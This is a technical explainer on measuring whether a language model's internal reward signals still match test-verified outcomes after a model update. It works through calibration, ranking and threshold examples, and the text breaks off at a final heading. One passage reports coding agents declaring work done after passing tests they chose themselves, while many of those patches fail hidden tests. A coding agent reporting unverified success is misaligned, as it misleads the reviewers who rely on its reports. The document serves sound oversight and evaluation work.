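# Detecting drift between a model's internal reward signals and verified outcomes after an update

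## Internal reward signals and verified outcomes

An internal reward signal is a number that engineers compute from a language model's inner workings, or from the probabilities it assigns to words, to estimate how likely the model's current attempt at a task is to succeed. A verified outcome is the result of that attempt as measured by a check independent of the signal, such as a suite of software tests. Once developers know that the signal matches outcomes for one version of a model, they can use it to decide which attempts to keep and which to send to a human reviewer. Models change often, and detecting drift means checking whether the signal still matches outcomes after a change. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its behaviour, and does not imply that the model wants anything.

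One example is a coding agent, a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It produces a patch, a set of edits meant to fix a fault or add a feature. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the internal activity of two openly available models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, over 22,714 attempts at 1,231 software-engineering tasks. They ran the tests on every version of the code that the agents produced and trained a small classifier to predict, from the internal activity alone, whether the current code would pass. The classifier was accurate enough to be useful for the Qwen model.

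Suppose a team lets any patch that such a classifier scores above 0.8 skip the first round of review, and then replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Both models in the study have internal states of 2,048 numbers, so a classifier built for one would still run on the other and produce scores without an error message. The team would need new test results to know whether a score of 0.8 still corresponds to the same chance of passing.

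### Probes, checkpoints and thresholds

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer of the model updates in turn. The model then converts the final hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from another model's hidden states. Silva and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. They put all attempts at a given task in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe could not score well by recognising the task. As a control they retrained the probes on shuffled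 labels, and performance fell to chance. The probes worked best on the middle layers. Their success shows that the hidden states contain information about the tests but, as the researchers point out, not that the agent uses it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing checkpoint, usually on narrower data or towards a narrower goal. A candidate is a new checkpoint or fine-tuned model that may replace its predecessor. The same text will generally produce different hidden states in the candidate and its predecessor.

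Three notions describe how well a signal matches outcomes. The first is ranking. If $S^+$ is the signal on a randomly chosen success and $S^-$ the signal on a randomly chosen failure, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S^+ = S^-),$$

so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. (The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that gave the measure its name.) The best probes for passing the tests reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the Qwen model and 0.73 on Laguna. When Silva and colleagues carried the Qwen probes from one collection of tasks to the other without retraining, the figure dropped to 0.77 in one direction and 0.78 in the other.

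A signal $S$ interpreted as a probability is calibrated if its values match actual success rates, that is, if $P(\text{success} \mid S = s) = s$. For example, 70% of the patches that score 0.7 should pass. A decision threshold, such as the 0.8 in the example above, turns the signal into a yes or no. This determines two error rates, the share of failures accepted and the share of successes rejected, which together are called the operating point.

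Scores can have one of these properties without the other. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order is the same, but the scores are no longer calibrated and no patch can score above 0.8. The opposite happened on one of the two task collections, where more than 92% of program versions were at least syntactically valid. The probes for validity ranked these versions poorly, with an AUROC below 0.60, but had a good Brier score, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. This is possible because a probe that always predicts the overall success rate is close to the truth most of the time.

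### Four kinds of signal

Most internal reward signals in the literature are variants of the four in the table. The temporal-difference error is a by-product of the value estimate but has its own row because its scale differs.

| Signal | Computed from | Meant to predict | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Hidden state, through a probe | Whether the finished answer will be correct | 0 to 1, a probability |
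| Temporal-difference error | Two successive value estimates | Whether the latest step helped or hurt | −1 to 1 |
| Self-certainty | The whole next-token distribution at every position | Which of several answers is more likely to be correct | 0 upwards, no ceiling |
| Implicit reward | Probability of the response under two models | Which of two responses a judge would prefer | Any number |
| Endogenous reward | Raw logits | The quality of each token or step | Any number |

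**Value estimates.** Let $s_t$ be the prompt together with everything that the model $M$ has written up to step $t$, let $s_T$ be the finished response, and let $r(s_T)$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of the partial response as

$$V^{M}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\,r(s_T) \mid s_t\,\right],$$

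which is the probability that $M$, carrying on from $s_t$, ends with a correct answer. No probe is needed to measure it: one can let the model finish the response many times and count the successes. The probe is a cheap substitute for all that sampling. The temporal-difference error is the change in value from one step to the next,

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a line of reasoning that lifts the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 has an error of +0.3. With a smaller $\gamma$ the value that the probe learns is the success probability shrunk a little for every remaining step, and then even this signal is no longer strictly a probability.

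Some estimates of this kind are available early in the reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave 1,500 mathematics problems to two models of 8 billion parameters and fitted linear probes to their hidden states at fixed points in the reasoning. After four tokens, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined the entropy of the next-token distribution with the length of the text so far never exceeded 0.59. However, half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe could predict correctness fairly well just by detecting difficulty. The early AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. The probe therefore picks up some property of the question, but also seems to pick up something about the particular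 attempt.

**Self-certainty.** Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a signal that needs no training. At each position in the response it measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens lies from the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and then it averages over positions. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, and a vocabulary of $W$ tokens,

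$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nW}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\log\bigl(W\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr).$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split of probability scores 0, a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.5, and a split of 99 to 1 scores about 1.6. The inner sum weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so in a real model the score depends mostly on the tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of being selected.

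Kang and colleagues hypothesised that higher scores go with correct answers. On harder competition problems, with 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped. Some wrong answers also received spuriously high scores, and on mathematics with clear final answers, choosing the top-scoring response was less accurate than a simple majority vote over the same samples. The researchers therefore used only the rank, which is sensible when only the order of the scores is informative. Each of $N$ responses adds $(N - \text{rank} + 1)^p$ votes to its final answer, so $p = 0$ gives the plain majority vote. In later work, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) averages over only the most probable tokens, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes how other researchers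 have used the score as a training target.

**Implicit reward.** Preference training teaches a model from pairs of responses of which a judge has preferred one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to do so without a separate reward model, on the ground that a language model trained like this already defines one. For a policy $\pi$ (the model in training) and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the checkpoint where training began), the implicit reward is

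$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with $\beta$ a fixed positive coefficient. It is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the best policy for a given reward under a penalty for straying from the reference: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives the log-ratio above plus a term $\beta \ln Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. It does not cancel between prompts, so a reward of 3 on one task and 1 on another licenses no conclusion about which attempt is likelier to succeed, and a single threshold across tasks has no principled meaning.

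*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how an implicit reward model would generalise compared with an explicit one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden state, much as a probe does, but training also adjusts the underlying language model. They trained both types from six starting models on the same preference data. The implicit version was less robust when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones. Their theoretical analysis attributes this to how the rewards change during training. An explicit reward depends on a response mainly through its hidden representation, whereas an implicit reward depends on the specific tokens, so raising it for one response can leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another with the same meaning.

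A rival explanation held that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every node once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told valid from invalid cycles in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, without generating a single valid cycle, so the rival explanation fails, at least on this task. When the researchers moved from general conversation to mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. Their weakness concerns wording, which very often changes with a new checkpoint.

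**Endogenous reward.** The last signal treats the logits themselves as estimates of future reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, assume that the logit $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ for token $a$ in state $s$ is a "soft" action value, a quantity from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards keeping one's options open. From it they compute a state value and then a reward for each token:

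$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{\hat{Q}(s,a')/\alpha}, \qquad \tilde{r}(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - \gamma V(s_{h+1}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a temperature and $s_{h+1}$ is the state after the token. This $V$ is different from the success probability $V^M$. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that a language model's logits are optimal action values under some reward. The proof obtains that reward by solving for whatever function makes the equations balance, and nothing in it ties the function to correctness. Chen and colleagues concede that the plain version of the signal measures statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction, and they use the rest of their method to try to correct this. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyses a related fault in a simpler variant, the log-probability of each token under a fine-tuned specialist model. Maximising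 that quantity one token at a time means always picking the most predictable token, which produces trivial text.

The formula can also complicate comparisons between versions. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position raises $V$ at that position by the constant without changing any probabilities. Two checkpoints with identical output could therefore have different endogenous rewards.

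### The sparse reward subsystem

Of the four signals, the value estimate most plausibly represents success, and Xu and colleagues examined where in the hidden state it is located. They trained a two-layer neural network as a probe, using temporal-difference learning. At each step of a response, the probe's estimate was trained to match its own estimate one step later, and at the end to match the actual result, right or wrong. They preferred this to training the probe to predict the final result directly at every step, because a direct predictor can rely on fixed features of the question.

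They then pruned the probe. For each coordinate of the hidden state, which the study calls a neuron, they summed the absolute values of the weights leading from it into the probe. They removed the coordinates with the smallest sums and measured the AUROC again, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning, the AUROC on two mathematics benchmarks stayed roughly steady until less than 1% of the coordinates remained. The researchers called these remaining coordinates "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to the worth of a stimulus. A second probe, trained to predict temporal-difference errors, also worked with nearly all of its inputs removed, and they called its remaining coordinates "dopamine neurons".

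The researchers also switched these coordinates off, because being able to predict from them does not show that the model relies on them. In a related 7-billion-parameter model, they set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zeroing these neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left accuracy at 77.0%, and zeroing coordinates that matter to a probe for next-token prediction left it at 76.4%. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%. With the layer 2 value neurons off, scores on two tests of factual recall hardly changed, with one rising from 42.6% to 46.2% and the other falling from 27.2% to 24.2%.

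Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence, and they name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different samples of the model's answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those whose activations are unusually large. Their own data give some support to the second. When they chose coordinates using Wanda, an existing pruning method that considers activation size but not reward, accuracy in layer 3 fell to 48.2%. The intact factual recall is evidence against general damage, but a factual answer is only a few words long, while a mathematical derivation runs to hundreds of tokens, over which a small disturbance may accumulate.

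The signal is a modest predictor in practice. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged an AUROC of 0.67 before the answer began, using the best pruning level. A linear probe on the full hidden state averaged 0.60, and question length alone averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Estimates improve as the model generates its answer, and at the final token the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

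### Verifiers and their errors

All of these figures depend on labels that say which attempts succeeded. Those labels come from a verifier, such as a test suite for code, an answer key for mathematics, or a proof checker for formal proofs. An outcome counts as verified when the check that produced it does not depend on the signal under examination. The check should also be independent of the model, because a coding agent that writes and runs its own tests has some control over what they cover. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B in which the agent had just passed a test of its own choosing, and checked each patch against tests hidden from the agent. In 52% of the runs, the agent had chosen the module or file that holds the hidden tests, and 28% of those patches failed. Where it had run other tests from the repository, or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

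Hidden tests can also accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. They can accept a wrong patch because they do not exercise the faulty behaviour, and *Done, But Still Working* notes that even tests which fail before a repair and pass after it can admit incorrect patches. To guard against this, *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark for work on AI infrastructure, requires each test to pass on the known correct patch in three consecutive runs, which catches tests that pass only by luck. Each test must also fail on the original code, on a set of deliberately broken patches, and on a "hollow" patch that has all the right function names but raises an error whenever anything calls the new functions. Tests may reject a correct patch because they insist on the exact wording of an error message, or on an order of results that the task never specified. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for generating coding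 tasks, has an agent review every assertion for such restrictions, replace them with checks on behaviour, and rerun the revised tests on a reference solution. Chen and colleagues object that answer keys give full credit for a correct final number even if the reasoning was a lucky guess.

Such errors enter directly into the apparent calibration of a signal. Suppose that a verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong attempts and rejects a fraction $b$ of right ones. Attempts with a true success rate of $p$ will then pass at the rate

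$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, attempts that are right half the time pass 57.5% of the time, and those that are right one time in ten pass 27.5% of the time. A signal that matched the truth perfectly would therefore look far too pessimistic on hard tasks. A probe trained on the verifier's labels would look accurate because it has learned to predict what the verifier accepts.

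### A value belongs to one model

Even with a perfect verifier, an update to the model changes both the probe's prediction and the quantity it predicts, $V^M$. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected return from a state when an agent follows a specific policy (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025), and here that policy is the model $M$. If the predecessor would complete a half-finished patch successfully in 40 of 100 tries, a probe that returns 0.4 for it is right. If a more capable candidate completes the same patch in 70 of 100 tries, 0.4 is wrong, although neither the text nor the probe has changed. The candidate's hidden states will usually differ as well, so the probe may well return another number, which could be closer to 0.7 or further from it. The candidate also writes different text, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*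 (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) observes that a reward model must extrapolate further from its training data as the policy it scores evolves.

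## What it means for the relation to drift

An update can change a model's signals, its outcomes or both, so a definition of drift has to cover the two together. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) addresses the same problem in weather forecasting. It uses the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which records how often each forecast value occurs with each outcome. For a model, let $S$ be the signal on an attempt, and let $Y$ be 1 if the attempt passes verification and 0 if it fails. The relation between signal and outcome is the joint distribution $P(S,Y)$ over a stated set of tasks, and it has drifted if the candidate's distribution differs from the predecessor's.

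There are two ways to factor this distribution, which Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, sets out for weather forecasts:

$$P(S,Y) = P(Y \mid S)\,P(S) = P(S \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

A team that interprets the signal as a probability relies on $P(Y \mid S)$, the success rate at each signal value. $P(S \mid Y)$ describes how the signals are distributed among the successes and, separately, among the failures. AUROC and the error rates at a threshold depend only on $P(S \mid Y)$. An update can change one of these conditional distributions and leave the other intact. Brown also calculates that a full description of the relation takes 25 numbers when there are 13 possible forecast values and two outcomes. Even a signal with three values takes five, so no single score can describe the relation completely.

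### Three updates to one model

Suppose a predecessor attempts 1,000 coding tasks. Its signal is 0.2 on 300 of them, 0.5 on 400 and 0.8 on 300, and the success rates in the three groups are exactly 20%, 50% and 80%. The 500 successes and 500 failures form 250,000 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher signal in 153,600 pairs and the same signal in 68,800, so, counting ties as half, the AUROC is (153,600 + 34,400) / 250,000 = 0.752. The team accepts every patch with a signal above 0.55 without further review, so it accepts 300 patches, and 80% of them work. The table shows three candidates that might replace this model.

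| Version | Signals | Tasks at each signal | Successes at each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 300, 400, 300 | 60, 200, 240 |
| Case A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 300, 400, 300 | 60, 200, 240 |
| Case B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 300, 400, 300 | 150, 280, 270 |
| Case C | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 300, 400, 300 | 150, 200, 150 |

In Case A, every task has the same outcome as before, but its signal is 0.1 higher. The AUROC is still 0.752 because the tasks are still in the same order. But the middle group has moved from 0.5 to 0.6 and crossed the threshold, so the team now accepts 700 patches, of which only 63% work. The share of failing patches it accepts rises from 12% to 52%.

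Medicine offers a parallel, although it involves two competing models rather than an update. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison, in 2 million British patients, of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which both estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. But at the usual threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206. Updating a language model can have a similar effect on probes that detect harmful prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that one probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, with almost no change in AUROC.

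In Case B, the candidate solves 700 tasks instead of 500, but the signal on each task is unchanged. The average signal is therefore still 0.5, which is now 0.20 too low. The AUROC falls to 0.700 because the candidate improved most where the signal was low, with 90 extra successes at 0.2 and only 30 at 0.8. The threshold accepts the same 300 tasks, and 90% of those patches now work.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report a similar history for EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, and EuroSCORE overestimated mortality by more. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The parallel with Case B is incomplete because the patients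 also changed. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% as surgeons operated on older patients.

In Case C, half of the attempts succeed at every signal value, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the signal does not help predict success. The model still produces each signal value as often as before, and its overall success rate is still 50%, so $P(S)$ and $P(Y)$ are unchanged. $P(Y \mid S)$ has changed, but a team that tracked the signals and the success rate on separate charts would not see it.

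### Changes in the mix of tasks

The relation can also shift when the model and the probe stay the same. Suppose that the 400 tasks with a signal of 0.5 consist of 200 small bug fixes, of which 70% succeed, and 200 new features, of which 30% succeed. The success rate at 0.5 is then 50%. If the next evaluation has 300 bug fixes and 100 features at this signal, and each kind succeeds at the same rate as before, the success rate at 0.5 will be 60%. The relation shifts because the signal reduces each task to one number, which doesn't distinguish bug fixes from features. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines the general problem of whether a stable relation between inputs and labels remains stable when only part of the information in the inputs is kept.

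For this reason the definition refers to a stated set of tasks. Comparing a predecessor on last month's tasks with a candidate on this month's mixes changes in the model with changes in the tasks. Even with a fixed set, an overall figure can mislead. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, warns that pooling unlike cases can mask variations in performance and bias the result towards the most common kind of case. A candidate could become harder to predict on new features and easier to predict on bug fixes, with no change in the pooled AUROC.

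Machine learning has names for changes of this kind. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of medical AI, defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs, $P(X)$, with $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed, and concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ fixed. With the signal $S$ in place of $X$, Cases B and C are both concept shifts, although one comes with a better model and the other with a worthless signal. Case A fits none of the strict definitions, because both $P(S)$ and $P(Y \mid S)$ change. The names help in choosing a statistical correction, but a team can't use them to determine whether anything has gone wrong.

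In Case B, $P(S \mid Y)$ changed, so the case is not label shift, even though the success rate rose from 50% to 70%. Under label shift, $P(S \mid Y)$ would have stayed fixed, and so would the AUROC and both error rates. The success rate at each signal would still have changed, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out can happen under label shift in general. By Bayes' rule, these rates would have become 37%, 70% and 90%, but in Case B they are 50%, 70% and 90%. A larger share of the successes now has a signal of 0.2 (21%, against 12% before), so the signal separates successes from failures less well.

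### Four properties that can fail separately

A team usually needs only the property its decisions depend on to stay fixed, not the whole joint distribution. The four candidates are the ranking, the operating point, calibration at each value of the signal (the definition used so far), and calibration on average, which requires only that the mean signal equal the overall success rate.

Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2019 article, place the two kinds of calibration on a scale of four levels. They call agreement on average "mean" calibration, the lowest level, and agreement at each value "moderate" calibration, the third. "Weak" calibration comes between them and also requires that the predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious overall. "Strong" calibration, the highest level, requires the prediction to be right for every combination of inputs, which they regard as utopian. Each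 level implies the ones below it, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes, but not the ones above. In Case C the signal has the right average but is wrong at both ends. In the example of bug fixes and features, the signal had moderate calibration without strong calibration. It was right at 0.5 overall but wrong for each kind of task, so a new mix of tasks was enough to make it wrong overall.

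Small changes to the example show how the properties separate:

- If the signals become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the outcomes stay the same, then the ranking, the average and the 300 accepted patches are all unchanged. Only calibration at each value fails, because attempts at 0.9 succeed 80% of the time.
- If an update shuffles the outcomes among the 700 tasks below the threshold, the ranking gets worse, but the operating point is the same.
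- If the signal is 0.5 on every task, it is perfectly calibrated for the predecessor and has an AUROC of 0.5. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the same observation about a constant forecast, which can be perfectly calibrated without any ability to discriminate.

An update can worsen both the ranking and the operating point without changing calibration at any value. Suppose a candidate improves and its signals rise to match, so that 100 tasks now have a signal of 0.2, 400 have 0.5 and 500 have 0.8, with success rates still at 20%, 50% and 80%. A patch at 0.8 is as likely to work as before, but 26% of all failures now pass the threshold, up from 12%, and the AUROC falls from 0.752 to 0.716. A team could still promise an 80% success rate among accepted patches, but could no longer promise to catch 88% of failures.

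Real forecasts also show such trade-offs. Brown compares two sets of forecasts of in-flight aircraft icing, one made 12 to 18 hours ahead and the other 1 to 8. The short-range forecasts were better at distinguishing icy from ice-free occasions. Their mean probability of ice was 0.29 higher when ice occurred than when it did not, compared with 0.14 for the longer-range forecasts. But they overestimated the chance of ice by 0.11 on average, while the longer-range forecasts were almost unbiased. When the short-range forecasts gave a 50% chance of ice, it occurred only about a quarter of the time.

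### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Two common scores summarise how far a signal is from the observed success rates. Suppose that the signal takes values $p_1, \dots, p_K$, that a share $w_k$ of attempts has the value $p_k$, and that a fraction $q_k$ of those attempts succeeds. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the signal and the success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - q_k|.$$

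The value is 0 for the predecessor, 0.10 in Case A, 0.20 in Case B and 0.18 in Case C. It is therefore worse for the signal that still ranks attempts fairly well than for the one that carries no information.

A real probe's signals are continuous and hardly any two attempts share a value, so there is no group of attempts from which to compute $q_k$. The usual solution is to put neighbouring values into bins and compare averages within each bin. Bins can hide errors. In Case C, a single bin from 0 to 1 gives an error of zero because the average signal is right. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) use a version of the error that squares the gaps. They explain that without some assumption about how smoothly the success rate varies with the signal, any estimator can be badly wrong, and more data do not reduce the worst-case error.

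They propose to sort the attempts by signal, multiply each attempt's residual $Y - S$ by the next attempt's, and average the products. If the signal is right, the residuals vary independently around zero and the products average out to about zero. If the signal is consistently too high or too low in some region, neighbouring residuals there tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average. The measure's expected value never exceeds the squared calibration error, but it can be much smaller when the error changes sign rapidly from one signal value to the next.

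The Brier score, the average squared gap between signal and outcome, also includes information about how well the signal separates attempts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Among the attempts with signal $p_k$, a fraction $q_k$ succeeds and contributes $(1-p_k)^2$ each, and the rest contribute $p_k^2$ each. Expanding the squares gives

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

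The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over the groups, it equals the total variance minus the variance between groups. Let $\bar y$ be the overall success rate. The total variance, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, is the uncertainty. The variance between groups, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar y)^2$, is the resolution, and the average squared gap between signal and success rate, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, is the reliability. The score combines them:

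$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared version of the calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between signal values, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall success rate.

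| Measure | Predecessor | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Mean signal minus success rate | 0 | +0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| Resolution | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.232 | 0.304 |
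| Failures accepted at 0.55 | 12% | 52% | 10% | 30% |
| Successes rejected at 0.55 | 52% | 12% | 61% | 70% |

In Case A, the Brier score rises by only 0.01, while the share of failures accepted more than quadruples. A uniform shift of 0.1 adds little squared error, but its practical effect depends on how many tasks lie just below the threshold.

In Case B the components are more informative than the total. Calibration and resolution both get worse, but the score rises less than it otherwise would because the candidate's outcomes are less uncertain. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecast should at least have a resolution greater than its reliability term, which is equivalent to a Brier score lower than its uncertainty. The signal in Case B doesn't meet this standard, because it scores 0.232 and always predicting 0.7 would score 0.210. But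 if the team replaces the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the reliability term drops to zero and the score falls to 0.186. In Case C, the same correction can do no better than replace every value with 0.5, which gives a score of 0.250.

Resolution doesn't show whether success rates rise or fall with the signal. If the predecessor's success rates were reversed, at 80%, 50% and 20%, the resolution would still be 0.054, but the AUROC would be 0.248 and the threshold would select the worst patches. AUROC is the better check for a signal that might have reversed.

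### Hard examples

Suppose that a candidate solves all 1,000 tasks. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, compute AUROC from the fraction of failures that score below each success. With no failures, both AUROC and the share of failures accepted are undefined. The calibration measures are still defined, and they show that the mean signal is 0.50 below the success rate. The Brier score is 0.304, the same as in Case C, so it can't by itself distinguish a perfect candidate with a pessimistic signal from a mediocre one with a meaningless signal.

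With a single failure, the AUROC would be defined again but hardly informative. It would be 0.85 if that failure had a signal of 0.2, and 0.15 if it had a signal of 0.8. The sensible conclusion is that the team can no longer measure ranking with this set of tasks and needs harder ones. Recording "no drift" because the AUROC showed no decline would be a mistake.

Some signals only rank attempts and cannot be read as success rates. Self-certainty has no upper limit, and an implicit reward can be any number. A team can still check whether attempts with a value of 3 succeed as often under the candidate as they did under the predecessor. The definition of drift as a change in the joint distribution covers this check, because it compares two versions and does not need the signal to be a probability. For an implicit reward, the comparison must also stay within each prompt, since values from different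 prompts are not on a common scale. If the team uses the signal only to choose the best of several attempts at the same task, adding a constant to every value, as in Case A, does not change its choices.

A ranking can remain useful even where every threshold fails. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, which is related to a success estimate but not the same. On new collections of videos, the probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76, but it was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.808 in one reported case. On one collection, the old threshold gave 58% accuracy, and the best possible threshold gave 73.1%, only slightly above the 72.7% from always answering "not ready". The researchers therefore evaluated the probe on selecting and stopping, which need only the order of the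 scores.

The last hard example is a signal that was already poor before the update. If the AUROC was 0.5 before the update and is 0.5 afterwards, with the same success rates at each value, the relation has not drifted and the signal is still useless. If an update turns the relation of Case C into that of the predecessor, the relation has drifted a lot and the team should welcome the change. Measuring drift compares two versions but does not show whether either is good enough. EuroSCORE already overestimated mortality by 1.5 percentage points at the start of the period, and a test for change alone would have treated that error as the baseline. A report on an update should therefore state the candidate's own values as well as the differences.

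### Should Case B count as drift?

Case B counts as drift under a common definition, even though the signal on every task is the same as before and the model is better. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Calling it drift also makes practical sense, because a value estimate is specific to one model, and 0.2 is wrong for a candidate that succeeds on half of those attempts. Because of this error, the team still sends 700 patches to reviewers after the update, as it did before. The share of those patches that already worked has risen from 37% to 61%, so reviewers now spend most of their time on working code.

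The argument against calling Case B "degradation" is that the word suggests a fault in the probe, which has none. If every improvement in a model raises an alarm, engineers will learn to ignore alarms. Guan and colleagues define degradation more narrowly, as a drop of more than a set amount in a chosen performance measure. Under that definition, whether Case B is degradation depends on the measure, because the AUROC fell by 0.052 while the success rate among accepted patches rose from 80% to 90%.

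Even the fall in AUROC may not reflect a worse signal, because cases that are more alike are harder for any predictor to separate. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a validation of 104 cardiovascular disease models. Their median AUROC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, which suggests that about a third of the decline came from the new patients being more alike. A stronger coding model may have the same effect, because it can now solve most of the tasks that used to separate easily into likely and unlikely successes.

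The arguments against calling Case B drift are more about blame and alarm policy than about the relation itself. Case B is drift because the signal no longer has the meaning the team gave it. The record should add that the outcomes moved and the signal did not, because this affects the remedy. Assigning new values to the three signal levels would repair the calibration in Case B without retraining the probe, but no relabelling would help in Case C. Whether a change is large enough to justify either step depends on the materiality margin, the smallest change that would alter a decision.

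## Which comparisons between model versions are sound

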